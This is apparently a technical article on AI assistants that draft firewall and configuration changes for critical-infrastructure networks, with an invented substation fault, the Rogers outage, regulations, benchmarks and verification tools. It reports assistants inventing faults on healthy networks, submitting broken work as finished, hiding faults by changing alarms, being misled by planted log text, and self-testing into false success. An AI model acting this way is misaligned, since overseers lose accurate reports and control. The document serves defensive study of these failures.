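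The filter was on the distribution routers, which pass traffic and routing information to the core. It kept the core from receiving the enormous list of routes that networks use to reach each other across the internet. Staff deleted the filter while cleaning up configuration files, committing the change on the first router at 4:43 a.m. The core routers then began receiving the list, and Rogers had set no limit on how many routes they would accept. The core began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 the routes had exceeded the memory of every core router.

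Mobile, home phone and internet service stopped across the country, and so did the Interac payment network. Many customers could not reach 9-1-1. The radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and did not switch to a competitor's network for the call.

The engineers had also cut off their own access to the equipment, because the network they used to manage it remotely ran over the same core and the operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other, so close to five hours after the outage began, the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Technicians had to travel to the routers, and they looked first at the core routers that had crashed. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, which made it hard to tell which one to reverse. It took about 14 hours to find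 the cause, and service returned gradually until the following morning.

Xona blames several failures besides the rating, including the missing limit on routes and an audit that did not flag the deletion, but only the rating removed the other chances to catch the mistake. The rating also relied too heavily on the success of earlier phases. Even if every phase had been equally risky, five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the same 95% standard that calls for 3,000 clean test drafts. The phases also differed, so success in the first five showed little about what would happen when somebody removed a routing filter.

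Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Xona found that the new one treats changes of that type as restricted and would therefore have rated the deletion "High", but added that only use would show how well such a complex method works. The approval table avoids the old problem more crudely, by leaving out past success. Leaving it out matters more with an assistant, which can make a long run of correct small fixes in weeks. A hundred successful restarts of a data collector are decent evidence about restarting data collectors, but they should not affect who approves a firewall rule.

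### Emergency changes

An emergency change is one where waiting for normal approval would probably do more harm than a mistake in the change. Operators need to write down which changes qualify, because nearly every fault feels urgent to the people handling it. An assistant adds to that pressure by drafting a fix in two minutes, which leaves approval as the only delay. When engineers wrote fixes by hand, the writing accounted for much of the delay.

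An emergency procedure can let checks happen later without giving the assistant any execute tools. The invented distributor lets one engineer apply a temporary firewall rule immediately if it names individual machines. The firewall deletes the rule after four hours, and a second person reviews it by the next morning. The assistant's rule admits a range of addresses, so it does not qualify and still needs two people. Meanwhile, the control room can send crews to the six substations to read the instruments and report by radio.

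A two-person rule only works if the second person can be reached during the fault. In the Rogers outage, the network that failed also carried the phone calls. An operator needs a way to contact approvers that does not use its own network, a named deputy for each approver, and a printed copy of the approval table. It should also count how often staff use the emergency procedure. If they use it every week, either normal approval is too slow or staff are using the emergency procedure to avoid it.

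### What the rules require

The North American grid standards and the EU's AI Act are binding on the organisations they cover. The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and FERC's audit report creates no new duties.

#### The joint guidance

In their guidance of 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners ask operators to send an assistant's recommendations through existing change management and to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved. They are more worried about systems that act than about systems that advise, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest triggers that bring a person in, such as a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor. They also want the AI's actions logged under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines. For a drafting assistant, this means the change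 record should name the assistant as the drafter and the engineer as the approver. If the engineer pastes the draft in under their own login, the record won't show that the assistant wrote it.

#### CIP-010 and the 2026 audits

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission describes as mandatory for the US bulk power system. CIP-010-4, in force since October 2022, governs changes to computer systems that NERC classes as high- or medium-impact. A company must authorise and document any change that departs from the recorded baseline. It must identify beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and verify afterwards that they still work. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change in advance, either on a test system or on the live one in a way that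 limits harm. If it uses a test system, it must document how that system differed from the live one. NERC waives advance testing in defined emergencies, such as a threat to life or an equipment failure, but the company must still authorise and document the change.

The standard does not specify how many people must authorise a change or whether a person or a machine may draft it. It may also miss a new rule on an existing firewall because, like a replaced model file, the rule may alter nothing that the baseline lists. Another standard, CIP-005, partly addresses this by requiring a reason for each permission through the firewall. But a true reason does not show that a rule is as narrow as it could be. "Restores substation readings" is true of the invented distributor's rule and would be equally true of a much narrower one. These standards may not cover the distributor at all, since they mainly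 concern the high-voltage grid and leave most local distribution to others.

FERC's audits for the year to September 2026 are the first sign of how regulators see AI tools under these standards. Ampyx Cyber reports that FERC staff found such tools increasingly embedded in networks the standards cover. The companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they managed the tools' access. FERC tied the finding to three requirements of CIP-004-7, on granting access to systems, revoking it, and controlling access to sensitive information about those systems.

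FERC's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which are all connected products, but the point about access also applies to an isolated assistant. The assistant should fetch documents with the permissions of the person asking, so that its answers do not reveal files that person may not open. The findings do not bind anyone directly. According to a notice in the previous year's edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), such staff reports are not binding even on the Commission. But companies can use them to anticipate what auditors are likely to ask about next.

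#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether an assistant counts as high-risk depends on the use its maker intends. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure or people, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An assistant that drafts firewall rules may therefore fall outside the high-risk category, while one that adjusts the pressure limits of a gas network probably would not. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which exempts many of the most isolated networks.

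The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for systems that identify individuals remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so it does not require two approvers for infrastructure.

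When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, so an operator buying a system should check which date now applies to it.

### The case against approving everything

Requiring a person to approve every action can leave too little time to check each one properly. Suppose an assistant produces 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift. An engineer who did nothing else would have 3.6 minutes for each, and would probably start approving them without checking. If 160 of them do not affect live equipment and can go ahead with only a log entry, the engineer has 18 minutes for each of the other 40.

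The need for speed is little reason to let language models act without approval. It does justify automatic protection relays, which grids have used for generations, because a relay has to trip in a fraction of a second and no one can approve an action that quickly. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* leaves time-critical control to conventional controllers with timing that engineers can bound, and gives language models slower, supervisory work. If an assistant takes several minutes to investigate a fault, a person can usually take several more to check its answer.

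When actions are too frequent or too fast to approve individually, people can approve limits instead. Engineers already do this when they set the range within which a controller may adjust a voltage, and IT departments do it with "standard changes", routine jobs that they authorise once as a type. An assistant could restart a stalled data collector without asking each time if the distributor had approved that type of action, capped the number of restarts per hour and given the assistant a tool that can only restart the collector. Even a tool this limited is an execute tool, so the distributor would have to raise the assistant's grade to allow it.

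An approved type of change can gradually expand to include changes that nobody examined. Somebody adds a second kind of restart, then a configuration line that usually goes with it, and after a year of good results the approval covers both. Something much like this happened at Rogers. To prevent it, the distributor can require two people to move any kind of change into a lighter class, accept only evidence from changes of that same kind, and have the permission expire whenever staff replace the model.

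Dropping approval for larger changes as well would leave the gates as the only protection, and they would not stop the invented firewall rule unless somebody had thought to write a limit on address ranges into the policy. Some critics favor dropping it because, they argue, tired people approve whatever they see. How often that happens and whether a second approver helps are empirical questions. If there are too many serious changes to review properly, the distributor can cap how many the assistant may draft in a shift and leave the rest to its engineers.

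## How the assistant turns a fault into a staged change

When an alarm arrives, an assistant that is allowed to stage changes gathers evidence, identifies a likely cause and writes a fix for a person to approve. Its model requests one piece of information at a time and uses each result to choose the next request. This lets it correct an early mistake, but its draft can only be as good as the information it can look up. The network's data shows when readings are missing, but it often doesn't show who the operator intends to have access to what.

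### Retrieval and tool calls

A language model produces only text, so ordinary software has to fetch information for it. The software gives the model a list of tools with a short description of each. To make a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and any details the tool needs, such as the name of a firewall. The software checks that the assistant's account has permission, runs the query and adds the output to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its step limit.

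In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) gave their assistants eight tools for repairing faulty networks. The assistants could list the routers, read a router's configuration, view a map of the network, see which requirements the network was violating, edit a working copy, check the edited copy, undo edits and submit. To make an edit, an assistant had to quote the text to replace, and the software rejected the edit unless that text appeared exactly once in the file.

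To save space, the software also removed tool outputs more than five steps old from the model's input but kept the model's own notes. After a long investigation, an assistant built this way bases the explanation of its conclusion partly on those notes, which may contain mistakes. A site should therefore save the original readings where the engineer can open them.

The assistant can usually search manuals and past incidents through another of its tools. It generally needs both documents, which describe how equipment should work, and device queries, which show what the equipment is doing now. Bilal and colleagues point out that the necessary information often exists but is hard to find because it is spread across tools that use inconsistent names. An alarm might use the name "Northfield" for a substation that the firewall lists only by address, and the assistant then needs an inventory that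 links the two.

### From the alarm to a cause

In the invented case, the assistant starts with recent changes and finds that engineers cleaned up the firewall rules half an hour before the alarm about the six substations. The clean-up may have caused the alarm, but it would be in the change log even if a failed cable were the real cause.

The assistant therefore writes down three explanations. The firewall may be blocking the two control-centre servers, which request the readings. The program that sends those requests may have stalled for these six substations. Or a communications link shared by all six may have failed. All three would produce the same alarm, so more evidence about the missing readings would not help it choose between them.

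The firewall's traffic log would look different in each case. If the firewall is blocking the requests, the log lists them as refused. If the program has stalled, no requests reach the firewall. If the link is down, the firewall lets the requests through but no replies come back. Bilal and colleagues' example incident follows the same order: recent changes first, then a few queries that distinguish between causes, then a proposed fix.

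The distributor's log lists refused requests from both servers to all six substations. The assistant then compares the current firewall configuration with the one from before the clean-up and finds that a rule allowing these requests was deleted. It identifies the right cause after about eight minutes.

### The proposed rule

The assistant writes its fix as a *configuration difference*, which lists only the lines to add or remove. In simplified notation, without the protocol and port that a real rule would include, the invented proposal looks like this, with a sufficient rule below it for comparison:

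```
Proposed:
+ allow from 10.20.0.0/16            to substations 1-40

Sufficient:
+ allow from 10.20.1.10, 10.20.1.11  to substations 4, 9, 17, 22, 31, 38
```

The "/16" means that the rule fixes only the first 16 bits of a 32-bit address, so it admits 2¹⁶ = 65,536 addresses. This is the distributor's whole maintenance range, which includes the two servers but also engineers' laptops and anything else someone plugs in there. The proposal permits 65,536 × 40 = 2,621,440 pairs of sender and substation, while restoring the readings requires only 2 × 6 = 12 pairs.

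The assistant proposed restoring the rule that the engineers had deleted that evening. Somebody had written that rule years earlier, for convenience, to open all the substations to the maintenance range. The distributor later wrote narrow rules for 34 substations, and the engineers who deleted the old rule believed that all 40 had one. The assistant's data supported restoring it, because the readings had arrived for years while the rule existed and stopped when it was deleted. The reason for the deletion was in a project plan that nobody had loaded into the search store.

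*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* sorts the information a network system can use into four layers: raw measurements, a structured picture of the current state, models of how the network behaves (including its policies), and outside knowledge such as documents and past incidents. The distributor's assistant could find the cause from the measurements and the current state, but it needed the policy or the project plan to see that the old rule was too wide.

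The assistant could still have done better with the data it had, because the traffic log listed the 12 blocked pairs and a rule allowing only those pairs would have restored the readings. One evening's log may miss other connections that need access, such as a maintenance laptop that an engineer uses at a substation twice a year. But people soon complain if a rule is too narrow, whereas nobody complains if it is too wide. The distributor's standing instructions should therefore limit the assistant to allowing traffic it has seen the firewall block, and require it to ask about anything else.

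Another approach starts with the policy. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes software that takes an operator's plain-language description of the traffic to allow and produces rules that permit only that traffic. It does not use a general model to write device commands directly, because earlier studies found low success rates when people prompted a chatbot for firewall rules. The method requires someone to state what they want to allow. During a fault, an operator is more likely to ask the assistant to restore the readings, which both rules above do.

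### The candidate configuration

The assistant now has to store the rule without making it live. Many network devices can hold it in what is known in NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network equipment remotely, as the *candidate* configuration. The candidate starts as a copy of the *running* configuration, which controls what the device does. Netconf Central's *Network Configuration Protocol* describes the candidate as a "global scratchpad". Software can edit it repeatedly, and the device's behavior doesn't change until someone commits the result.

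The device may also be able to validate a candidate before anyone commits it. *RFC 6241 NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) requires a device with this feature to check at least the syntax. It lists missing parameters and references to undefined items among the errors the device may find. The distributor's wide rule has none of these errors.

Everyone shares a "global" candidate, which can undermine approval. If the assistant puts its rule in the candidate and an engineer working on something else then makes an edit there and commits it, the device applies both changes, although nobody has approved the assistant's. *NETCONF and RESTCONF Private Candidate Datastores* (Cumming and Wills, 2026) gives this problem as the main reason for changing the standard. Locking the candidate prevents it but also keeps everybody else from editing. Enns warns of a related problem for firewalls: if nobody has locked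 the running configuration, someone can commit a partly written access list without its author knowing, and leave the device insecure or unreachable.

Cumming and Wills propose a private candidate for each connection, visible only to the user who made it. This suits short edits better than drafts that wait for approval, because the device discards the private candidate when the connection closes. Their proposal also has RESTCONF, a web-based counterpart to NETCONF, commit private candidates automatically, so an assistant using RESTCONF would apply its changes while appearing to stage them.

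An assistant can also skip the candidate configuration if its account allows it. Industrial equipment supports NETCONF too, and an example in Siemens' *RUGGEDCOM NETCONF Reference Guide* edits the running configuration directly. Enns lets device makers decide what each user may do, so an operator has to check each device model.

The invented distributor avoids these problems by keeping drafts in a folder that is not on the firewall. The assistant saves the rule there, along with the version of the configuration it started from, and the change system copies the rule into the firewall's candidate configuration only after approval.

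Some commercial tools for connected networks also hold AI-written changes for approval. *BackBox brings AI to network automation but keeps humans in control* (Dubie, 2026) describes one whose AI-generated automations cannot run until an administrator approves them. BackBox's chief executive told Dubie about a large service provider that discovered it had given an AI system enough access to change the network on its own.

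### How well models diagnose faults

Assistants have become good at finding real faults. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, December 2025) found that larger models were better at noticing a problem but still struggled to locate it and identify its cause. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the assistants it tested had nearly solved this kind of task, at least when the fault report was accurate.

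Tseng and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. They tested three assistants, two built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one on GPT-5, each with 22 tools and a limit of 20 turns. Runs averaged about six minutes. Another AI model graded each answer out of 1, with 0.7 for the correct diagnosis and 0.3 for the explanation. On the 80 scenarios with a real fault and an accurate ticket, the average score was 0.93. It barely changed when the ticket blamed the wrong device (0.96) or the wrong cause (0.91), because the real fault left evidence that the assistants could find.

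The three assistants did worse when the network was healthy and the ticket was mistaken. In 72 such scenarios, they reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs they finished. They usually disproved the reported symptom, but then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to blame. The assistant with the most false alarms also had the best-supported reasoning on these scenarios, so an engineer cannot rely on an explanation just because every observation in it is true.

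When Tseng and colleagues rewrote the mistaken tickets in several styles, false alarms rose to 47% of finished runs for tickets in which the reporter sounded unsure and named no devices or addresses. A confident but wrong claim did much less harm because the assistant could test it. An assistant has much more to test in an alarm that names six substations than in a phone call saying that the screens look odd. To guard against false alarms, a site can accept "no fault found" as an answer and include healthy networks in its own tests.

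ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba already use language models to diagnose faults in their networks. But according to Tseng and colleagues, the published evaluations of such systems cover real faults with accurate reports, so they do not show how often the systems raise false alarms in daily use.

### How well models write and repair configurations

Repair is much harder than diagnosis. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli et al., 2026) introduces Cornetto, a test built from 231 broken networks, each with 20 to 754 routers and up to eight simultaneous faults. The average network has about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the faults affect less than 1% of them. Each of the nine models received the configurations and a list of what no longer worked, and had one attempt to propose edits. Software then simulated the edited network.

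A repair counted as a success only if it restored everything and broke nothing else. The best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of cases, although it scored 77% for diagnosis. Some models identified the problem correctly but still wrote a poor fix.

Cornetto also gives partial credit through a fix score:

Fix score = restored ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

Each term counts requirements, such as "this router can reach that network" or "this router cannot reach that network". The score depends heavily on whether the list includes prohibitions. The distributor's wide rule restores all 12 connections, so it would score 12 ÷ 12, or 100%, against a list of only those 12. If the list also included 36 prohibited connections that the rule opens, the rule would score 12 ÷ 48, or 25%. Protogeros and colleagues created the faults themselves, so they can get the full list by analysing the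 correct configuration, which an operator does not have during an outage.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) tested whether models could configure a network from written instructions. Its 480 tasks used small emulated networks with real vendors' command languages. A model could read configurations, apply commands and check the results for up to 20 turns, and it passed a task only if the finished network passed every hidden check. But the checks covered unwanted behaviour only where the instructions explicitly forbade it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass while causing side effects that nobody tested for.

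Both benchmarks, and Asadli and colleagues' follow-up to Cornetto, include models small enough to run on a single 80 GB GPU:

| Test | What the figures measure | Small models | Larger or cloud-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tasks that passed every check | Qwen3-8B: 5–9%; Qwen3-32B: 23–42% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 66–79%; DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 74–85% |
| Protogeros and colleagues, one attempt | Fix score | GPT-OSS-20B: 2% | GPT-5 mini: 34%; GPT-5.2: 58% |
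| Asadli and colleagues, with tools | Fix score | Qwen3.5-9B: 19–20% | GPT-5 mini: 41–45% |

The ranges arise because Liu and colleagues ran each model with and without extended reasoning, and Asadli and colleagues ran each model with and without a checker it could use while working.

Small models also had trouble detecting their own failures. Qwen3-32B submitted a faulty configuration as finished in 37 to 40% of its runs, compared with 3 to 15% for the DeepSeek models. The stronger models used more than half of their actions to check the network, while Qwen3-8B used a much larger share than they did to change it. The faulty submissions are probably the most worrying result for an isolated site, because an engineer has little reason to suspect a small model's draft when it looks finished.

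Tools considerably reduce how often a model breaks requirements that were previously met. GPT-5 mini's rate of such breakages, calculated over the same total as the fix score, fell from 13.3% in a single attempt to 4.4% with tools, and to 1.3% when it could also run the checker as it worked. Its fix score fell from 45% to 41% with the checker, apparently because it became more cautious. This seems a good tradeoff for a control network, though the checker used the same answer key as the final grading.

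Newer models have overtaken all those in the table, so current ones would probably score higher. Isolated sites get the improvement later because the models they can run lag behind the best. The test networks imitated those of offices, campuses and internet providers, and none included a substation. A distributor can use the results to decide how carefully to check an assistant's drafts, but it has to measure the error rate on its own equipment.

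### Four kinds of faulty proposal

A draft may be wrong about the cause of the fault, the size of the fix, the current state of the network, or what counts as fixed. The examples in this table are also invented.

| Error | Example at the distributor | What engineers would see after applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | Restart the program that requests readings | Readings still missing |
| Right cause, fix too wide | Admit the maintenance range to all 40 substations | Readings return |
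| Correct fix for an outdated state | Admit a server by an address it no longer has | That server still gets no readings |
| Fix that hides the fault | Repeat the last readings when no new ones arrive | Alarm clears, screens show old values |

Engineers would soon notice a pointless restart or an old address, because the problem would still be there. The wide rule and the repeated readings would be harder to notice, because both clear the alarm, which normally means a fix has worked.

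An assistant can misdiagnose a fault because it investigates poorly, for example by stopping at the first suspicious entry in the change log, or because its evidence is bad. Planted text in a log or ticket can mislead it, so the software should label the source of each piece of information, and the assistant should confirm the cause with a reading from a separate device before drafting anything. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tests a prototype that ties each observation to its source and time, with checks meant to reject outdated evidence and evidence from the wrong device.

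Besides restoring an old rule, an assistant can make a fix too wide by replacing the addresses it was given with others of its own. Liu and colleagues found models making such replacements, possibly because they had seen similar configurations in training. In one case, a model replaced a task's link addresses with an entirely new scheme that was internally consistent but did not match the task. In a firewall rule, such a substitution could admit machines that nobody mentioned.

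Drafts become outdated while they wait for approval. Cumming and Wills propose that the device refuse a commit if someone has changed the same settings since the draft began. This check catches two people editing the same rule, but it would miss a technician giving one of the distributor's servers a new address, because that doesn't change the firewall's settings. The rule would then admit the server's old address, and if the distributor later assigned that address to another machine, that machine would gain access to the substations. The assistant should therefore collect its evidence again if approval takes more than about an hour.

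An assistant is most likely to propose a fix that hides the fault when someone asks it to clear an alarm, because changing the alarm is often the easiest way to clear it. It might suggest a longer delay before the alarm sounds or a wider normal range. Sometimes that is the right repair, because badly set alarms go off for no reason. In the distributor's case, repeating the last readings would make six substations look normal while the control room could not see them, and operators would no longer know to send a crew. The assistant should disclose any change to an alarm, a display or a measurement in the first line of its draft.

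## Checking a proposed fix and presenting the evidence

Software can test much of what a staged change would do before anyone approves it. These tests are useful because the wording of a change is a poor guide to its effects, even when the change is a single line, like the firewall rule in the invented case. The faults that Protogeros and colleagues planted in their test networks altered less than half a percent of the configuration lines on average, but broke almost 7% of the requirements on how traffic should flow.

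The distributor's change system runs several checks on every draft in the holding folder, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources. It then gives the approvers the results and the evidence behind the draft.

### Syntax and policy rules

A syntax check, which some devices run on a candidate configuration, takes seconds. It compares the draft with the grammar of the device's command language, and better versions also catch references to things that do not exist. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) describes one such reference on a university router, where somebody had mistyped the name of a filter list. Because the named list did not exist, the router accepted everything, so one department could have diverted traffic meant for others.

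A syntax check can also go out of date. If its grammar was written for older firmware, it may reject a valid command or pass one that the device now interprets differently. Even an up-to-date check doesn't test whether a rule is sensible, so it passes the distributor's wide rule.

Policy rules, such as the distributor's ban on office computers reaching a substation, catch mistakes that somebody has thought of. They miss everything else, including harm that arises only when several rules combine. They also depend on lists that someone has to maintain. If the office computers get new network addresses and nobody updates the list, a proposed rule that lets those addresses reach a substation will pass the check.

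The wide rule passes because the distributor's policy doesn't limit how many addresses a rule can admit. A limit of, say, 16 senders per rule would block this draft but still allow a rule that admitted 16 wrong machines.

### How reachability analysis works

Reachability analysis uses configuration files to compute which machines can communicate. Bilal and colleagues define the basic query, Reach(s, t, c), as true if traffic of type c from sender s arrives at destination t without a device dropping it or sending it round in a loop. Isolate(s, t, c) is true when Reach(s, t, c) is false.

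The best-known tool for this is Batfish, which *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) still describes as state of the art. It needs only copies of the configuration files, so it can run on a server inside an isolated network without sending anything to live equipment. Its developers, Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, explain the method, which works roughly like this:

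1. Batfish translates every device's configuration into one common format, whoever made the device.
2. It simulates the routers exchanging routes until the routes stop changing. This produces a forwarding table for each device.
3. It builds a graph of all the forwarding decisions and filters, and labels each link with the set of packets that can pass along it.
4. It starts with a set of packets at the sender, such as everything from the maintenance range. At each link it keeps only the packets that match the label. Where paths meet it merges the sets, and it repeats this until no set grows.
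5. Whatever arrives at the destination is the answer. Batfish can also show an example packet and the rules that the packet matched on the way.

Testing millions of sender and destination pairs one at a time would be slow, particularly since packets also differ in protocol and port. Batfish instead describes a set of packets by conditions on the bits of the packet header, which it stores compactly as a binary decision diagram. The maintenance range, for example, takes 16 conditions, one for each fixed bit. A header needs 261 variables regardless of the network's size, and Batfish can analyse networks of thousands of devices in minutes.

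Many firewalls let a reply through only if they have a record of the request, so Batfish runs its analysis in two passes. It first works out which requests can get through, then adds temporary permissions for the matching replies and runs the analysis in the other direction. The distributor needs both passes because a request that reaches a substation is useless if the reading cannot come back.

These tools have found many errors in networks that seemed to be working. Fogel and colleagues ran the original Batfish on two university networks whose operators knew of no bugs. It reported 191 violations of general consistency rules, and the operators confirmed 119 of them as undesired. The other 72 all concerned what would happen if a link failed. In some of those cases the operators had deliberately gone without a backup, and in others Batfish had modelled the network wrongly. The operators had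 fixed only 33 violations by publication, partly because some repairs were complex or needed new hardware. In *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017) ran another tool, Minesweeper, on 152 networks of a large cloud provider and found 120 violations, some of them potentially serious security holes.

Neither result gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the tools missed. But the results show that experienced staff can run a faulty network for a long time without noticing. A firewall rule that is too wide could go unnoticed in the same way.

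### Comparing access before and after

To judge a new configuration in isolation, the software needs a complete list of what the network should allow, and few operators have one. Comparing the configuration before and after a change is much easier. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using the example of a change to a cloud provider's worldwide network that took engineers four attempts over three weeks.

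The engineers wanted to stop traffic between two regions from passing through a third. Their first attempt had no effect because a setting in the third region overrode it, and they did not know how that region's routers were set up. Their second attempt moved the traffic, but a typo also diverted unrelated traffic. Their third attempt corrected the typo, and they then saw that the traffic they had moved was going back into the third region further along. This had also happened in the second attempt, but they had overlooked it among the other differences. The fourth attempt worked.

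The provider already had a tool that checked single configurations, but it did not help with these errors. The network had about a million classes of traffic, so nobody could write down the correct path for each. Xu and colleagues' tool instead lets an engineer state what should change and require everything else to stay the same. On that network of more than 1,000 routers, 93% of complex changes took fewer than ten terms to describe, and 80% of the checks finished within 20 minutes. Their tool does not handle firewalls that track connections, but Batfish also has a query for comparing two networks.

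The distributor's requirement is just as short: 12 connections should start working, and everything else should stay the same. The change system gets the 12 from the firewall's log of refused requests. It then computes which pairs of sender and substation the firewall allows before the change and after it:

New access = allowed after − allowed before

Excess access = new access − needed access

The other 34 substations have narrow rules that admit the two control-centre servers, so the firewall currently allows 34 × 2 = 68 pairs. Applied to the assistant's rule and to the sufficient one, the comparison gives these results:

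| | Wide rule | Sufficient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed before | 68 | 68 |
| Allowed after | 65,536 × 40 = 2,621,440 | 80 |
| New access | 2,621,372 | 12 |
| Needed connections restored | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Excess access | 2,621,360 | 0 |

Testing whether the readings return checks only the fourth row, where the two rules are identical. An operator who chooses a model by fix score alone could be misled in the same way. In Protogeros and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 had a higher fix score than Claude 4.5 Opus (58% against 44%), but it also broke more requirements that the network had previously met (8.6% against 3.5%, as a share of the same total).

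The 2.6 million figure overstates the danger, since most of those addresses belong to no machine. If 300 machines used the range, the rule would open about 12,000 working pairs. That is still a thousand times what the distributor needs, and the next laptop someone plugs into the range would get access to every substation without further approval.

The comparison has to cover all possible traffic. Engineers at Xu and colleagues' cloud provider normally inspected only traffic seen in the past hour, because there could be more than 10,000 differences and an experienced engineer could review only tens a day. For the distributor, checking only recent traffic would miss the problem, because nobody has used the unwanted access yet.

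Bilal and colleagues also suggest using such comparisons to detect ambiguous requests. If two drafts both pass the checks but would handle some traffic differently, the request was ambiguous, and the assistant should ask a question instead of choosing. The wide rule and the sufficient rule both restore the readings and satisfy the written policy, so the assistant should have asked whether anything besides the two servers needs access.

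### When the model of the network is wrong

An out-of-date configuration can reverse the result. Suppose the change system used a copy of the configuration from the previous midnight, before the clean-up. That copy still contains the old rule, which allows the same 2,621,440 pairs as the assistant's draft. The comparison would find no new access, and the approvers would read that the rule is harmless.

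A simple safeguard is to run the analysis without the fix first. If the model is current, it should reproduce the fault and show the firewall blocking the two servers from six substations. If it shows the servers reaching those substations, either the copy is old or the fault lies somewhere the model does not cover. Either way, the other results can't be relied on until someone finds out why.

Batfish can also misread a current configuration. Brown and colleagues expected small differences between software versions to cause trouble, but they rarely did. Most errors came from undocumented device behaviour, such as what a router does when a setting refers to an undefined policy. The developers look for such cases by building small test networks with real device software and comparing the results with Batfish's. They say this has greatly reduced errors but does not guarantee that Batfish will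 match a real device. Batfish supports firewalls from large makers such as Palo Alto and Check Point, but an operator with specialised industrial firewalls has to check whether it supports those too.

Fogel and colleagues assume that a router does what its configuration tells it to, so their analysis will not find bugs in the router's software. It also checks only whether traffic can get through, not what the traffic does on arrival. Many control protocols use the same port for requesting a reading and for opening a breaker, so a connection that permits one usually permits the other.

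### Digital twins and test rigs

Staff can apply the change to a digital twin and watch what happens. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to build one. Calculation, as in Batfish, scales to large networks but leaves out traffic. Simulation includes traffic but simplifies the devices. Emulation runs the manufacturers' real software on virtual machines, which is more faithful but needs far more computing power. A physical copy is the most faithful but covers the smallest part of the network.

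An emulated twin can catch problems that appear only when the software is running. At the distributor, the program that requests readings might have stopped contacting the six substations after too many failures, and would then need a restart even with the firewall open. A twin that included the program would show this. But twins often leave out old equipment. If no emulator exists for a 20-year-old substation controller, engineers usually substitute a simple program that answers every request, and the test then proves little about the controller.

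Auge and colleagues at Cisco and the telecom company Swisscom built a system in which AI agents read the description of a change, write a test plan and run it on a twin. The twin combines Batfish with traffic simulation but does not yet include emulation. In trials on invented changes and past incidents from a major internet provider, the system detected every error and took six to seven minutes. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 cloud model that recent open-weight models outperform, so an isolated site could probably run something similar.

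The agents tailor their tests to the purpose of the change, for example by checking that one particular route has gone instead of examining all reachability. This saves time, but if the purpose is to "restore readings from six substations", the natural test checks only whether the readings return. A site that uses such agents should also run the full before-and-after comparison.

A test rig uses real equipment. The distributor keeps a spare firewall and a spare substation controller on a bench, both with the same firmware as the live ones. A rig can reveal faults that software models leave out, such as an old controller that freezes when two machines contact it at once. It takes hours to set up and covers only a small part of the network, so it can miss problems that appear only at full scale. The Rogers core routers failed when the list of routes exceeded their memory, and a rig carrying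 a few hundred routes would not have shown that fault. Rigs also go out of date, usually because someone upgrades the live firewalls and forgets the spare.

Applied to the invented rule, the five checks give these results:

| Check | With current data | With data from before the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Pass | Pass |
| Policy rules | Pass | Pass |
| Reachability comparison | 2,621,360 excess pairs | Pass: no new access |
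| Digital twin | Pass: readings return | Pass: readings never stopped |
| Test rig | Pass: readings return | Pass: readings never stopped |

The more demanding checks miss this error because staff use them to see whether something works. Staff could catch it by also trying to reach a substation from a machine that should have no access. During a fault, the distributor runs the first four checks on every firewall rule but skips the rig, because six substations would be out of view for hours while staff set it up. It uses the rig for changes that a crew would have to travel to undo.

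### Keeping the checks independent of the assistant

An assistant can use these tools while it drafts. Protogeros and colleagues recommend this because models that get only one attempt at a fix often break something else. But approvers should see results from a separate run by the change system, which the assistant cannot influence.

The main reason is that an assistant that gets the task wrong will probably get the test wrong too. The distributor's assistant treated the task as restoring the readings. If it also chose the test, it would check the 12 connections, find them all working and report success. If it supplied the configuration copy, any error in the copy would affect the draft and the check in the same way. If it summarised the results, approvers might read "all checks passed" instead of the tool's list of 2.6 million new pairs.

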